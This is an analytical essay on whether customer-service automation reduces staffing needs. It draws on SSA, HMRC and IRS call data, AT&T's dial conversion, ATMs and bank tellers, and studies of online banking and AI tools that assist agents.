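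The line received 93.5 million calls that year. Automation handled 34.7 million, and staff answered 33.1 million. About 25 million ended without service because callers hung up in the queue, missed the agency's callback, never got one, or found every line busy. Automated calls were 37% of calls received but 51% of callers served, so the agency could truthfully have published either figure as the automated share.

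Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. The number of callers served rose by 65%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how the number of calls answered by staff changed.

| Callers served | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By automation | 3.6 million | 34.7 million | +31.1 million |
| By staff | 37.5 million | 33.1 million | −4.4 million |
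| Total | 41.1 million | 67.8 million | +26.7 million |

The 2024 total is 67.8 million divided by 1.65, and the number of calls staff answered is that total minus twelve months of automated calls. Because the inputs are rounded, the fall in staff-answered calls could be from about 4 to 5 million. Staff therefore answered about one fewer call for every seven that automation added. If each extra automated call had replaced a staff-answered one, staff would have answered only about 6 million calls in 2025.

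Even the fall of 4.4 million may owe little to automation. The number of employees available for the line fell 13%, from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025, and fewer employees answer fewer calls. The cut was political. In March 2025 SSA's leaders set a goal of shedding 7,000 staff, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Someone who knew only that automated calls had risen tenfold while the workforce shrank might wrongly conclude that bots had replaced the missing employees.

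In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones. The line ended the year with about 4,900 people available, more than at the start. Callers still wanted far more staff time than the agency supplied. Nextgov reports that they abandoned 21.3 million calls in the queue, and that those who stayed on hold until someone answered waited 59 minutes on average. On such a line, any hours a bot saves go first to people who would otherwise have hung up, so automation can greatly improve the service without reducing the number of employees the agency needs.

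Several things besides automation raised the 2025 figures. The Social Security Fairness Act, which affected more than 3.2 million beneficiaries, brought a surge of calls between January and March. The old phone system gave busy signals once about 12,000 callers were waiting across all its queues, while some single queues in the new system could hold up to 40,000. Many callers served by automation in 2025 might therefore have heard a busy signal a year earlier. The inspector general did not audit the 2024 figures, which came from the old system.

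The agency also overcounted automated calls at first, because it treated each automated response as a call. A caller who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's address counted twice. The agency corrected the method in April 2025, and the inspector general describes the figures as accurate from May. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, using the agency's published data, reports that automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September 2025. That is little more than half the year's average of 2.9 million automated calls a month. Twelve months at September's level would total about 19 million automated calls, about 16 million more than in 2024. This estimate is probably too low, because the first months of the year were much busier than September, but even this rise would be more than three times the fall in staff-answered calls.

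SSA did exclude from its total the 3.8 million callers who left the automated system from May to September 2025 without giving a response or completing a task. An ordinary containment rate would have included them, because none reached an agent. They averaged 760,000 a month, and adding that many would have raised September's 1.6 million by nearly half. A caller who answers the bot once, hears something irrelevant and hangs up still seems to count as served. A lawyer at a Philadelphia legal aid group told AARP that the bot cut off some clients when it treated their question as answered, though she also said it had improved dramatically since its launch.

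Frank Bisignano, who runs the agency, told members of Congress that he had overseen a redesign of its statistics page to emphasise automated calls over waiting times, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. The agency's announcement, *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), gives a combined figure of 40% of calls for "intelligent call routing" and automated voice handling. Routing can send a call to an employee, so the 40% may include calls that staff answered and can't safely be compared with the previous year's 37%.

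### How often self-service solves the problem

None of these counts measures whether callers got the right answer. Of the Social Security callers who answered a survey question after their call, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. But the agency didn't survey the half of callers who dealt only with automation, so it has no comparable figure for them.

HMRC has better data. In the first 11 months of 2023–24, 88% of surveyed users of its digital services said they had achieved what they needed that day, compared with 71% of callers who spoke to an adviser. But digital services get the easier requests, and only about 5% of users answered the survey. HMRC also tracks how many people finish the tasks they start online. For six of the ten most common tasks, more than 70% finished. Only about half finished claiming marriage allowance, and fewer than a third finished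 claiming tax relief on work expenses.

HMRC's chatbot shows how far a containment rate can be from a resolution rate. HMRC reported that 66% of users did not ask to move to a webchat with an adviser. National Audit Office auditors asked the bot 53 routine tax questions and judged that a customer would probably need an adviser for about half of them. The auditors' questions may have been harder than the typical user's. But advisers were not always available for webchat, and some users who needed help probably left without it.

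There is less evidence on the IRS's bots. TIGTA tested 53 keywords on a chatbot for people who owe tax, and for 44 of them the bot either didn't recognise the term or gave an inadequate response. Its scripted answers did better, though auditors thought 29 of 206 conversation paths needed improvement. The audit did not cover the IRS's voicebots, which have let callers make payments and set up instalment plans since 2022.

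The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, has asked for a measure of whether bots resolve taxpayers' problems. Responding to the office's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the IRS pointed to surveys that already ask users whether the bot helped. Officials admitted that nobody collected or reviewed the answers for the chatbot that TIGTA examined.

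Newer AI systems can automate far more than these scripted bots. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer support system that automated 84% to 88% of its work in each of the four full weeks that its developers monitored after launch. Experts reviewed 747 interactions from a trial and found at least one error, such as an action the customer didn't need, in 9.3% of those the system handled, compared with 25.9% for the control group. Critical errors were rare, at 0.7%. An automation rate doesn't reflect these errors, and an interaction with a small error may still solve the customer's problem, so a company would have to measure resolution separately.

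Customers rated only 5.55% of the roughly 70,000 support conversations that *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) analyses. Software that classifies conversations by emotional tone covers all of them but misses customers who give up quietly. Among conversations with a neutral tone, satisfied customers gave an average rating of 4.3, while dissatisfied customers with an unresolved issue gave 3.3.

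Human agents also fail to solve many problems, so it would be unfair to expect bots to solve every one. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration listened to 200 calls to two IRS phone lines in early 2025 and judged that 26% of callers did not get good service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. The effect on staffing depends on how many extra contacts follow a bot's failure compared with a human agent's.

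### Whether handle times rise after automation

Government records should show whether handle times rise once machines take the shortest contacts, but SSA and the IRS provide little evidence. SSA published average handle time on its website for part of 2025, then removed it in July while keeping the number of automated calls. The IRS's handle time for chats is wrong, possibly because employees left finished chats open and the system took up to four hours to close them. In the most extreme record, one employee appeared to be handling 603 chats at once.

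HMRC's records are much more useful.

| | 2019–20 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 (estimate from 11 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls answered by advisers | 26.3 million | 20.5 million | 16.3 million |
| Average handle time | 11 min 24 s | 13 min 48 s | 15 min 4 s |
| Total adviser hours on calls | 5.0 million | 4.7 million | 4.1 million |

Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, HMRC advisers answered 22% fewer calls, but each call took 21% longer, so total hours fell by only 6%. Multiplying the 5.8 million drop in calls by the old handle time gives an expected saving of 1.1 million hours, but HMRC saved about 0.3 million. The lognormal formula in the previous section gives the same 6% if σρ is about 0.8, where σ is the spread of call lengths and ρ is the correlation. That value is close to strict shortest-first automation.

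That match is weak evidence for easiest-first automation, though, because other things could have lengthened the calls. The National Audit Office suggests that advisers may have become less efficient, and that callers may have raised more issues once they got through. Tax affairs also became more complicated, as the number of people paying the higher rate of income tax rose by 38% and more people freelanced or worked for several employers. Many people who used to contact HMRC about tax credits also moved to a benefit run by another department. HMRC struggled to distinguish the effect of harder calls from that of slower advisers.

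HMRC's staff numbers followed phone hours more closely than answered calls. Its frontline customer service workforce shrank by 9% between 2019–20 and 2023–24, while answered calls fell by 38%. Most of the staff reduction was in the department that handled tax credits, which were leaving HMRC. In personal tax, the largest department, the workforce fell by only 4%. Advisers also process letters, so their number would not track phone hours exactly.

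### Turning a containment rate into agent-hours

The quick method multiplies contained contacts by average handle time. It assumes that every contained customer would have reached an agent, had a contact of average length and never come back. A better estimate replaces each of these assumptions with a measurement:

agent-hours saved = E × c × (a × h − r × k)

E is the number of contacts entering the automated system, and c is the containment rate. The share of contained contacts that would otherwise have reached an agent is a, and h is the mean number of hours an agent would have spent on each. The share of contained contacts that lead to a later contact with an agent about the same problem is r, and k is the mean length of those later contacts.

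Suppose the bank's chatbot receives a million contacts a month instead of 1,000, and contains 700,000 of them. Agents' contacts averaged six minutes overall before the bot arrived, so the quick method gives 70,000 hours saved. Of the 700,000 contained contacts, 350,000 are from customers whom the bot kept away from agents, and 100,000 are from customers who phone the next day and would have phoned anyway. So a is 450,000 ÷ 700,000, or 64%, and r is 14%. If the automated requests used to take four minutes and the next-day calls take eight, the bot saves 30,000 hours but agents spend 13,300 hours on the next-day calls, a net saving of 16,700. At 120 productive hours a month per agent, that is the work of 139 agents, compared with 583 by the quick method.

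The result depends heavily on a, the number companies are least likely to know. If only 175,000 customers would otherwise have contacted an agent, instead of 350,000, the net saving falls to 5,000 hours, or 42 agents. A bot with the same containment rate could even add to agents' work if it led to enough repeat calls.

The bot also affects how long agents spend with the 300,000 customers it transfers. If it passes on their details and shortens each call by 30 seconds, the bank saves another 2,500 hours of agents' time, but it loses as much if customers have to repeat everything and each call takes 30 seconds longer.

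A company can read E and c from its system logs. It needs past handle times, broken down by reason for contact, to estimate h. HMRC had these, but its auditors could not tell how it used them when planning digital services. To measure r, the company must follow customers across phone, chat and letters for long enough to include those who take a while to get back in touch, which most of HMRC's systems could not do. To measure a, it needs a group of customers who don't get the bot, ideally chosen at random, so that it can compare their contacts with agents to everyone else's.

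## Telephone operators and bank tellers

Between 1919 and 1978 AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, used machines to replace the operators who connected local calls, one city or exchange at a time. Economists can therefore compare cities that already had the machines with cities that did not yet have them, which is close to the comparison a company needs to judge its bot. Half a century after AT&T began, American banks started installing cash machines, eventually hundreds of thousands of them, and the number of bank tellers held steady for decades before it fell. In both cases, national employment in the occupation was a poor guide to what the machines were doing.

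### Why AT&T took decades to replace its operators

In the early network, every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at a local exchange, where an operator connected calls by plugging wires into sockets. In 1920 about 2% of all working women in the United States were telephone operators, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*. Among young women aged 16 to 20, it was the fifth most common occupation. (AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.)

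Mechanical switching passed the work to the caller. Each turn of a rotary dial sent an electrical pulse to the exchange, where the pulses moved a series of selectors that connected the two lines. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries, emergencies and subscribers without a dial, so the machines took the simplest calls first, much as bots do. But AT&T began with the largest cities, where connecting calls by hand was hardest. In 1917 its engineers expected dial to cut the number of operators in those cities by 70% to 80%.

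Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented automatic telephone switching in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and converted its last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the delay to the many other activities that depended on operators. Operators timed calls and wrote the billing tickets, and the company had designed its telephones, directories and numbers for them. In big cities, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. Callers could not dial the name themselves until AT&T put letters beside the digits on the dial, which let them enter its first few letters.

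A simple model shows why a company might not automate such a task. Each activity, such as billing, combines a task of its own with the shared task of connecting calls. Automating either task cuts the activity's cost by α/2, and doing both in the same way, whether by hand or by machine, saves a further β. An activity then costs 1 − β if people do both tasks, 1 − α/2 if machines only connect the calls, and 1 − α − β if machines do both. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating only the call connections would therefore raise the company's running costs, so it wouldn't do this even if the equipment were free. It has to either automate everything at once, which is slow and expensive, or wait for better machines.

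Market size explains most of the remaining delay. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion at 45,000 subscribers. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections. The saving from dial then grows the same way, so a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much, and small towns had little to gain. By 1940, telephone companies had at least partly converted 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample to dial, compared with 31% of those ranked between 101 and 500 and 7% of the rest.

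### What happened in the cities that converted

Feigenbaum and Gross dated the conversions by searching AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Local papers nearly always reported a conversion because readers needed to know when to start dialling. The main analysis covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 converted before the 1940 census. AT&T usually converted cities of that size all at once and larger cities in stages.

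Feigenbaum and Gross counted the young, white, American-born women working as operators in each city, using the censuses of 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940. They then compared the change after a conversion with the change over the same years in cities that had not converted. They adjusted for permanent differences between cities and for trends that vary with age and city size. The comparison still relies on the assumption that converted cities would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. Employment, marriage and schooling among young women had moved similarly in both groups before conversion, which supports this assumption. The timing of conversions was also partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not convert until March 1939.

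The number of young operators was growing before a city converted. Afterwards it fell by 50% to 80%, starting immediately. Feigenbaum and Gross found in their other study that the number of operators of all ages fell by nearly 50%. Total telephone employment in these cities fell less, by about 30%, because the companies hired more clerks and mechanics. They also kept a larger share of their older operators, probably because long-distance and emergency calls needed experience.

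The national count looks very different over the same years. The table uses Feigenbaum and Gross's census figures, and its third column applies their percentages to the totals. "Bell" means AT&T's group of companies.

| Census | Operators in the telephone industry | Of these, white American-born women aged 16–25 | Operators at other employers' switchboards | Bell telephones on dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
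| 1910 | 73,030 | 52,000 | 2,400 | None |
| 1920 | 134,630 | 92,000 | 5,740 | Almost none |
| 1930 | 182,040 | 108,000 | 22,830 | 32% |
| 1940 | 152,700 | 42,000 | 41,170 | 60% |

In the 1920s the Bell companies put almost a third of their telephones on dial, but the number of telephone company operators rose by 35%. This is consistent with the halving in converted cities, because the network was growing quickly and most of it was still manual.

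A rough calculation shows how much automation the growth hid. Suppose operators were spread evenly across telephones, other companies converted at the same rate as Bell, and conversion halved the operators needed. Without dial, the industry would then have needed about 217,000 operators in 1930 instead of 182,000, which implies that dial had automated about 35,000 jobs. In 1940 it would have needed 218,000, which implies 65,000 automated jobs. On these assumptions, the number of operators the industry would have needed without dial grew by 61% in the 1920s and hardly at all in the 1930s. If conversion removed 70% of operators, the low end of the engineers' forecast, that number grew by 74% in the 1920s and 12% in the 1930s.

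Dial spread at about the same pace in both decades, but the work grew more slowly in the second, presumably because of the Depression. The number of operators fell once growth could no longer offset the machines, as the staffing identity implies for an industry in which automation advances steadily and demand stops growing.

Conversions to dial typically came with higher telephone rates, which AT&T justified by the cost of the equipment. Dial therefore did not create this demand by making calls cheaper, whereas falling cloth prices had raised demand enough to keep nineteenth-century weavers in work. The machines may still have helped the network grow, since AT&T believed that big-city switchboards had become a bottleneck.

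### What a forecaster would have seen in 1930 and 1940

By 1930, the number of operators had fallen by about half in cities that had converted to dial, but telephone companies nationwide employed two and a half times as many operators as in 1910. Someone with only the national totals would reasonably have concluded that dial was no threat to operators. A forecaster could have discovered the losses without waiting for the census by following a few exchanges through a conversion, because newspapers were reporting them.

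Other measures could have misled the forecaster even when they correctly signaled decline. Among white, American-born working women aged 16 to 20, the share employed as telephone company operators fell from 4.5% in 1920 to 4.0% in 1930, but something other than dial must explain most of that drop. The share fell most in small towns, few of which had converted to dial. It fell from 5.1% to 4.0% in towns of 2,000 to 5,000 people, but only from 4.9% to 4.8% in cities above 200,000, where AT&T had concentrated its machines. In the big cities, growth at the remaining manual exchanges was probably hiding the losses at the converted ones.

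Telephone companies employed 16% fewer operators in 1940 than in 1930, a decline that a forecaster might still have blamed on the Depression. Across all industries, the number of operators fell by only 5%, because offices, hospitals and hotels had hired operators for their own switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross found that this hiring happened at the same time as conversions to dial service but was not caused by them.

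Operators' ages had changed far more than their number. Between 1930 and 1940 the number of young women at telephone company switchboards fell by 61%, while the number of all other operators rose by 48%. AT&T's internal memos put turnover at up to 40% a year, so a company could shrink its workforce quickly by hiring fewer beginners. Recruitment was a far more sensitive measure of automation than headcount, although the Depression must also have reduced hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross's figures end in 1940, and wartime copper shortages then halted conversions, so they can't show whether the decline continued.

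### Who lost from the conversions

Women already working as operators fared worse than those who came of age later. To trace women who had changed their names on marriage, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had built online. They followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, a decade later, and compared them with neighbours of similar age and background who did other work, in converted and unconverted cities.

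Operators whose city converted were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators ten years later, about a third below the rate elsewhere. Those aged 26 or over were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among women who were still working, conversion raised the chance of moving to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. Similarly, a small government survey from the time found that 51 of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities were working again a year later, but only 18 of them for the telephone company.

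The employment rate of young women who reached working age after a conversion to dial barely changed. Dial eliminated jobs that had employed 0.66% of this group, but the estimated share with any job rose by 0.03 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. More young women worked as typists, secretaries and waitresses. Much of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had never employed secretaries, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as new work of the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. Wages did not clearly fall either, but the data could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

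In the cities that the first years of the Depression hit hardest, employment among young women did fall after a conversion. Elsewhere, young women's overall employment figures would not have shown that one of their main occupations was disappearing.

### Cash machines and the growth in branches

Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine at a branch on Long Island in 1969. The number of machines reached about 100,000 by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. The number of tellers also rose, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

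The timing does not support the common reading of that comparison, that the machines were good for tellers. Adam Schickling, chief economist at the investment firm Vanguard, describes the number of tellers as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If both accounts are right, most of the doubling happened in the 1970s, when cash machines were still rare. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, also argues that technology alone did not drive what happened to tellers. A World Economic Forum (2016) article, which counts tellers as full-time equivalents, does find some growth after the machines spread widely in the late 1990s. It is safer to say that the number of tellers held up, and perhaps rose a little, while banks installed hundreds of thousands of machines.

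The best-known explanation comes from Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). Cash machines took over the most common teller tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits, so a branch needed fewer staff. Bessen reports that the number of tellers at a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Because branches cost less to run, banks competing for customers increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Tellers also spent less of their time handling cash and more selling loans and other products, particularly to small businesses, whose needs a machine could not meet.

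Bessen's figures show that branch growth offset most, but not all, of the effect of ATMs on teller jobs in cities. For every 100 urban branches with 20 tellers each in 1988, there were 143 with 13 each in 2004, so the number of tellers fell 7%, from 2,000 to 1,859. Rounding cannot fully explain the fall, since 19.5 tellers per branch in 1988 and 13.5 in 2004 would still give a fall of about 1%. If the national number did not decline, then either branches outside the cities added tellers or the average urban market is a poor guide to the total.

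### Whether deregulation opened the branches

Lower costs were only one reason banks opened more branches. The post on Conversable Economist accepts Bessen's data and adds that many states were relaxing their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, which let banks expand within states and across state lines. Some of the new branches would therefore have opened even without cash machines.

The effect of the machines on jobs depends heavily on that number. The next table continues the example of 100 urban branches, on the assumption that cash machines caused the whole reduction in staff per branch.

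| Urban branches and tellers | Branches | Tellers per branch | Tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2004, actual | 143 | 13 | 1,859 |
| 2004 without cash machines, if deregulation caused all the openings | 143 | 20 | 2,860 |
| 2004 without cash machines, if cash machines caused all the openings | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

If deregulation caused all the branch openings, the machines eliminated about 1,000 jobs for every 2,000 that existed in 1988, and the new branches hid the loss. If the machines caused all the openings, they eliminated only 141 per 2,000. Even on the second assumption, the most favourable to Bessen's account, the machines did not add teller jobs in the cities.

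The truth probably lies between these cases, and it may be impossible to separate the two causes completely. Lower running costs encourage banks to open branches, but only where the law allows them, and a change in the law matters more when branches are cheap to run. The assumption about staff per branch is also doubtful. If deregulation led banks to open many small branches in places where they had none, the average number of tellers per branch would have fallen even without automation.

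A researcher could test this much as Feigenbaum and Gross tested the effect of dial. States relaxed their rules at different times, so the researcher could compare branch openings and staffing in states that relaxed them early and late but had similar numbers of cash machines. Neither Bessen's article nor the blog post makes this comparison. Without it, the usual conclusion that automation saved tellers' jobs by making branches cheaper is less well supported, although the fall in tellers per branch is evidence that banks were using less labour in each one.

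### Mobile banking and the end of the growth

The United States had 339,200 tellers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. That is about 43% below the Ford School's round figure for 2010, an average fall of 3.7% a year. The bureau attributes the decline in bank branches to technology. Customers who deposit cheques by photographing them with a phone have one less reason to visit a teller.

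*Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) opens with a claim that the US vice-president, JD Vance, made in an interview: innovation makes workers more productive more often than it replaces them. Oks accepts that this was true of the cash machine. It took over some of the tasks inside a branch, but customers still came in, and tellers could do the rest. Mobile banking let customers manage their money without visiting a branch, which removed the setting where tellers' remaining skills were useful. A reply on DZone, a site for software developers, summarises the general lesson as the replacement of a whole way of doing business rather than the automation of tasks within it.

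By 2004, banks valued tellers partly as salespeople. Phone apps made that work scarcer without having to sell mortgages in person, because they removed the errands that brought customers into branches. A list of tasks would miss this effect. In the terms of the staffing identity, cash machines reduced the labour needed per visit, and mobile banking reduced the number of visits.

Oks's title still overstates the phone's role. In the Hacker News thread about the essay, *ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, commenters pointed out that cash machines had already cut the number of tellers per branch by more than a third, and that deregulation and a strong economy had hidden the loss. Oks mentions both the fall in tellers per branch and the deregulation, so his claim is about which technology ended the growth in total teller employment. It doesn't imply that cash machines did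 no harm to tellers' jobs.

The earlier trend could account for roughly three-quarters of the later decline. From 1988 to 2004, the number of tellers per urban branch fell by about 2.7% a year. Had that continued nationally after 2010 while the number of branches stayed the same, the 600,000 tellers would have become about 400,000 by 2025. A supporter of Oks could reply that the number of branches would have kept growing without the phone, and that phones also helped banks keep cutting staff at the branches that stayed open. The disagreement is therefore about why branch growth ended, and the 2008 financial crisis is another possible cause.

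The timing of customers' move away from branches is also a problem for Oks's argument. Schickling reports that branches were the main way of banking for 36% of customers in 2007, the year Apple released the first iPhone, and for 9% in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of customers therefore already relied mainly on something else, such as cash machines, telephone banking or a website, before smartphones were common. Schickling also points to a 2000 law on electronic signatures, since customers who can sign documents online need fewer appointments. Smartphones may have completed a change that older technology and new laws had begun. Some Hacker News commenters similarly objected that Oks distinguishes too sharply between banking apps and cash machines, since both are the same kind of self-service.

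### What a forecaster would have seen in 2004 and 2010

Someone looking only at the national total in 2004 could have concluded that ATMs did not threaten teller jobs. Banks had been installing them for 35 years and the number of tellers had not fallen. But tellers per urban branch had dropped by a third, so the total depended on new branches. At 13 tellers per branch, banks needed 54% more branches than in 1988 to keep the same number of urban tellers, and they had opened 43% more. A forecaster could have inferred that teller numbers would fall once branch growth slowed, but not when, because tellers per branch had already been falling for 16 years without any collapse in the total.

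In 2010 there were still around 600,000 tellers, and the claim that cash machines had created jobs seemed secure. When President Obama told an interviewer in June 2011 that "you use an ATM, you don't go to a bank teller", the employment figures appeared to refute him. The share of customers who banked mainly at a branch, already down to 36% three years earlier, was a better sign of where teller employment was heading. It comes closer to measuring demand for tellers than the number of branches does, because a bank can keep a quiet branch open for years, though it misses occasional visits by people who mostly bank online.

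Commentators were slow to notice the decline in teller jobs. In October 2019, Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* still presented tellers as workers whose jobs had survived the ATM, although teller numbers had been falling for much of the decade.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 294,500 tellers in 2035, 13% fewer than in 2025. It attributes the decline to mobile deposits, branch closures, video kiosks that let one teller serve customers at several places, and more capable cash machines that can issue cards and detect counterfeit notes. The bureau also expects 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave, so banks will keep advertising for tellers throughout the decline.

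This projection assumes that the decline slows to about 1.4% a year. If the pace since 2010 continued, only about 232,000 tellers would remain in 2035. A slower decline is plausible if the remaining visits are the hardest to move away from the counter, such as those by shopkeepers depositing cash or customers who don't use a smartphone. But the share of customers who rely mainly on branches has fallen by three-quarters since 2007, while the number of tellers has fallen by less than half since 2010. Unless the remaining visits take much longer or branches already have the minimum staff they need to open, banks can still cut tellers even if no more customers stop using the counter.

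## Experiments on whether self-service reduces the need for staff

National totals for tellers and branches can't show whether customers who start using a machine stop asking staff for help. Researchers therefore follow individual customers or agents and compare those who have a new tool with similar people who don't. Before generative AI, the tool was usually a website. Newer studies cover AI systems that advise agents, and a few cover systems that answer customers directly and pass what they can't finish to human agents.

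### Online banking and the branch

Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, studied a US bank with more than 3,000 branches that was urging customers to bank online, partly to save money. They randomly sampled 100,000 customers who signed up in 2006 and tracked their transactions from December 2004 to May 2007. About half of those with enough records never used online banking after signing up. From these people and others like them, Campbell and Frei chose a comparison group with earlier banking habits, balances and accounts similar to those of the 40,027 users.

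The table shows what changed for the more active half of users, relative to the comparison group.

| Channel | Monthly transactions before | Change after going online | Bank's cost per transaction (branch = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 1.75 | +9% | 1.00 |
| Phone agent | 0.31 | +4% | 0.94 |
| Cash machine | 3.41 | −10% | 0.31 |
| Automated phone line | 2.90 | −59% | 0.18 |
| Online | 0 | About 10 new transactions a month | 0.09 |

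Online banking mostly replaced another automated service, the phone line. In about 90% of online transactions, customers looked at their accounts, which they could already do by phone menu. Deposits and cheque cashing made up 86% of branch transactions, and the website offered neither.

Serving one of these active users became 18% more expensive, by the bank's own cost estimates. About a quarter of the increase came from branches and phone agents, whose combined cost rose by about 8%. Most of the rest came from the online transactions, which were cheap but numerous. The bank also had to add call centre staff to answer questions about the website.

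The evidence of an increase is stronger for branches than for phone agents. Active users' branch transactions rose by 0.53 a month, compared with 0.10 in the comparison group. Their calls to agents rose by 0.04 a month, the same as in the comparison group, so the 4% increase in calls appears only after statistical adjustment. That increase also shrank with time, from about a quarter more calls than expected in the first three months to about 4% more by the end of the first year.

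Customers also chose whether to use the service. Both groups' habits had followed similar trends before enrolment, and Campbell and Frei adjusted for changes in accounts and balances. But starting a business may lead someone both to log in more and to visit the branch more.

### Web portals and induced contacts

Kumar and Telang (2012), in *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, report a similar result for phone calls to a health insurer. They compared changes in calls among customers who did and did not use the insurer's web portal, and found that using it led to 14% more calls. Calls about information that was unambiguous and easy to find fell by 29%, but calls about ambiguous information rose substantially.

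Kumar and Telang's explanation is that the portal gave customers a lot of information about their policies, claims and coverage, and some of it raised new questions. A customer could check on the website whether the insurer had received her claim, but if she then saw that it had paid only part of the bill, she might phone to ask why. If half of all calls had been about clear information, calls about everything else must have risen by 57% to produce the overall increase.

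Induced contacts are those that would not have happened without the self-service tool. Because of them, a company can overstate how much the tool reduced calls, or even report a reduction when calls rose. Suppose an insurer's customers make 100,000 calls a month, and a portal raises that to 114,000. If the portal records 300,000 visits and 90% of them end without a call, the company could report 270,000 deflected contacts while its agents answer 14,000 more calls.

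The formula for agent-hours saved therefore needs another deduction, equal to the number of induced contacts multiplied by their mean length. In the earlier example, a bank's chatbot received a million contacts a month and saved 16,700 agent-hours after allowing for customers who phoned back about the same problem. If one in twenty of those contacts led to a new question that took an agent eight minutes, the saving would fall to 10,000 hours, or the work of 83 agents instead of 139. The bank can't find these calls by checking whether the bot solved the original problem, because they come from customers whose original problem was solved. It again needs a comparison group without the bot.

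Averages can also hide large differences between customers. *An Information Stock Model of Customer Behavior in Multichannel Customer Support Services* (2012) divides customers into "web avoiders" and "web seekers" by how readily they go online with a question. A company that tests a portal on volunteers will mostly learn about web seekers, so its results may not hold when it closes phone lines to push everyone else online.

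Induced contacts also occurred at a bank. Rice Business describes a study in which convenient channels increased customers' demand for service and the bank's costs. But both the insurer's portal and the online bank predate generative AI, and neither could explain a confusing statement to a customer. A good AI system can answer follow-up questions, so it might deflect some of the calls that a static page would have induced, but newer experiments are the way to test this.

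### AI assistance for agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of generative AI in customer service, tested a tool that assisted human agents and had no direct contact with customers. It examined 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions for a large software company. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to relevant documents, and the agents decided what to use.

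The company introduced the tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Because only two people ran the training sessions, agents on the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's change in performance with that of agents who did not yet have it.

With the tool, agents solved 15% more problems an hour, from a base of about two. The average chat became 8.5% shorter, falling from 43 minutes to about 39, and agents handled more chats at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats agents resolved hardly changed.

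Nearly all of the gain went to weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain and a small drop in quality. New recruits with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate others took eight to ten months to reach. Agents who had used the tool for a few months still worked faster when it broke down, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions.

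Customers were more polite to agents who had the tool and less likely to ask for a supervisor. Fewer agents quit, with most of the drop among newer ones. Both changes could reduce work that handle times don't measure, such as dealing with escalated complaints and training replacements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact centre agents leave each year and that replacing each one costs US firms $10,000 to $20,000.

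Managers chose which agents to train first and may have favoured the better ones. But the results held when the researchers used the date a team first got access instead of each agent's own date, and a randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar figures. More seriously, some subcontractors did not record quality consistently, so the 15% gain comes from only some of the agents.

If the number of problems to solve stays fixed, a 15% gain in output per hour cuts the agent-hours needed by 13%, so a centre with 1,000 agents would need about 870. A planner who put only the new handle time into the staffing identity would predict a cut of 8.5%, because that calculation leaves out the effect of agents handling more chats at once. With 60% annual turnover, the company could make the whole reduction without dismissing anyone. About 600 agents would leave in the first year, and the company would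 replace about 470 of them. Recruitment would therefore fall by 22%, compared with 13% for headcount.

The reduction in staff would be larger than this for a workforce of novices and smaller for a workforce of veterans. The tool could also make employers more willing to hire novices, since they become useful sooner. It shortened chats on both common and rare topics, so it could offset some of the rise in average handle time that comes from automating the easiest contacts.

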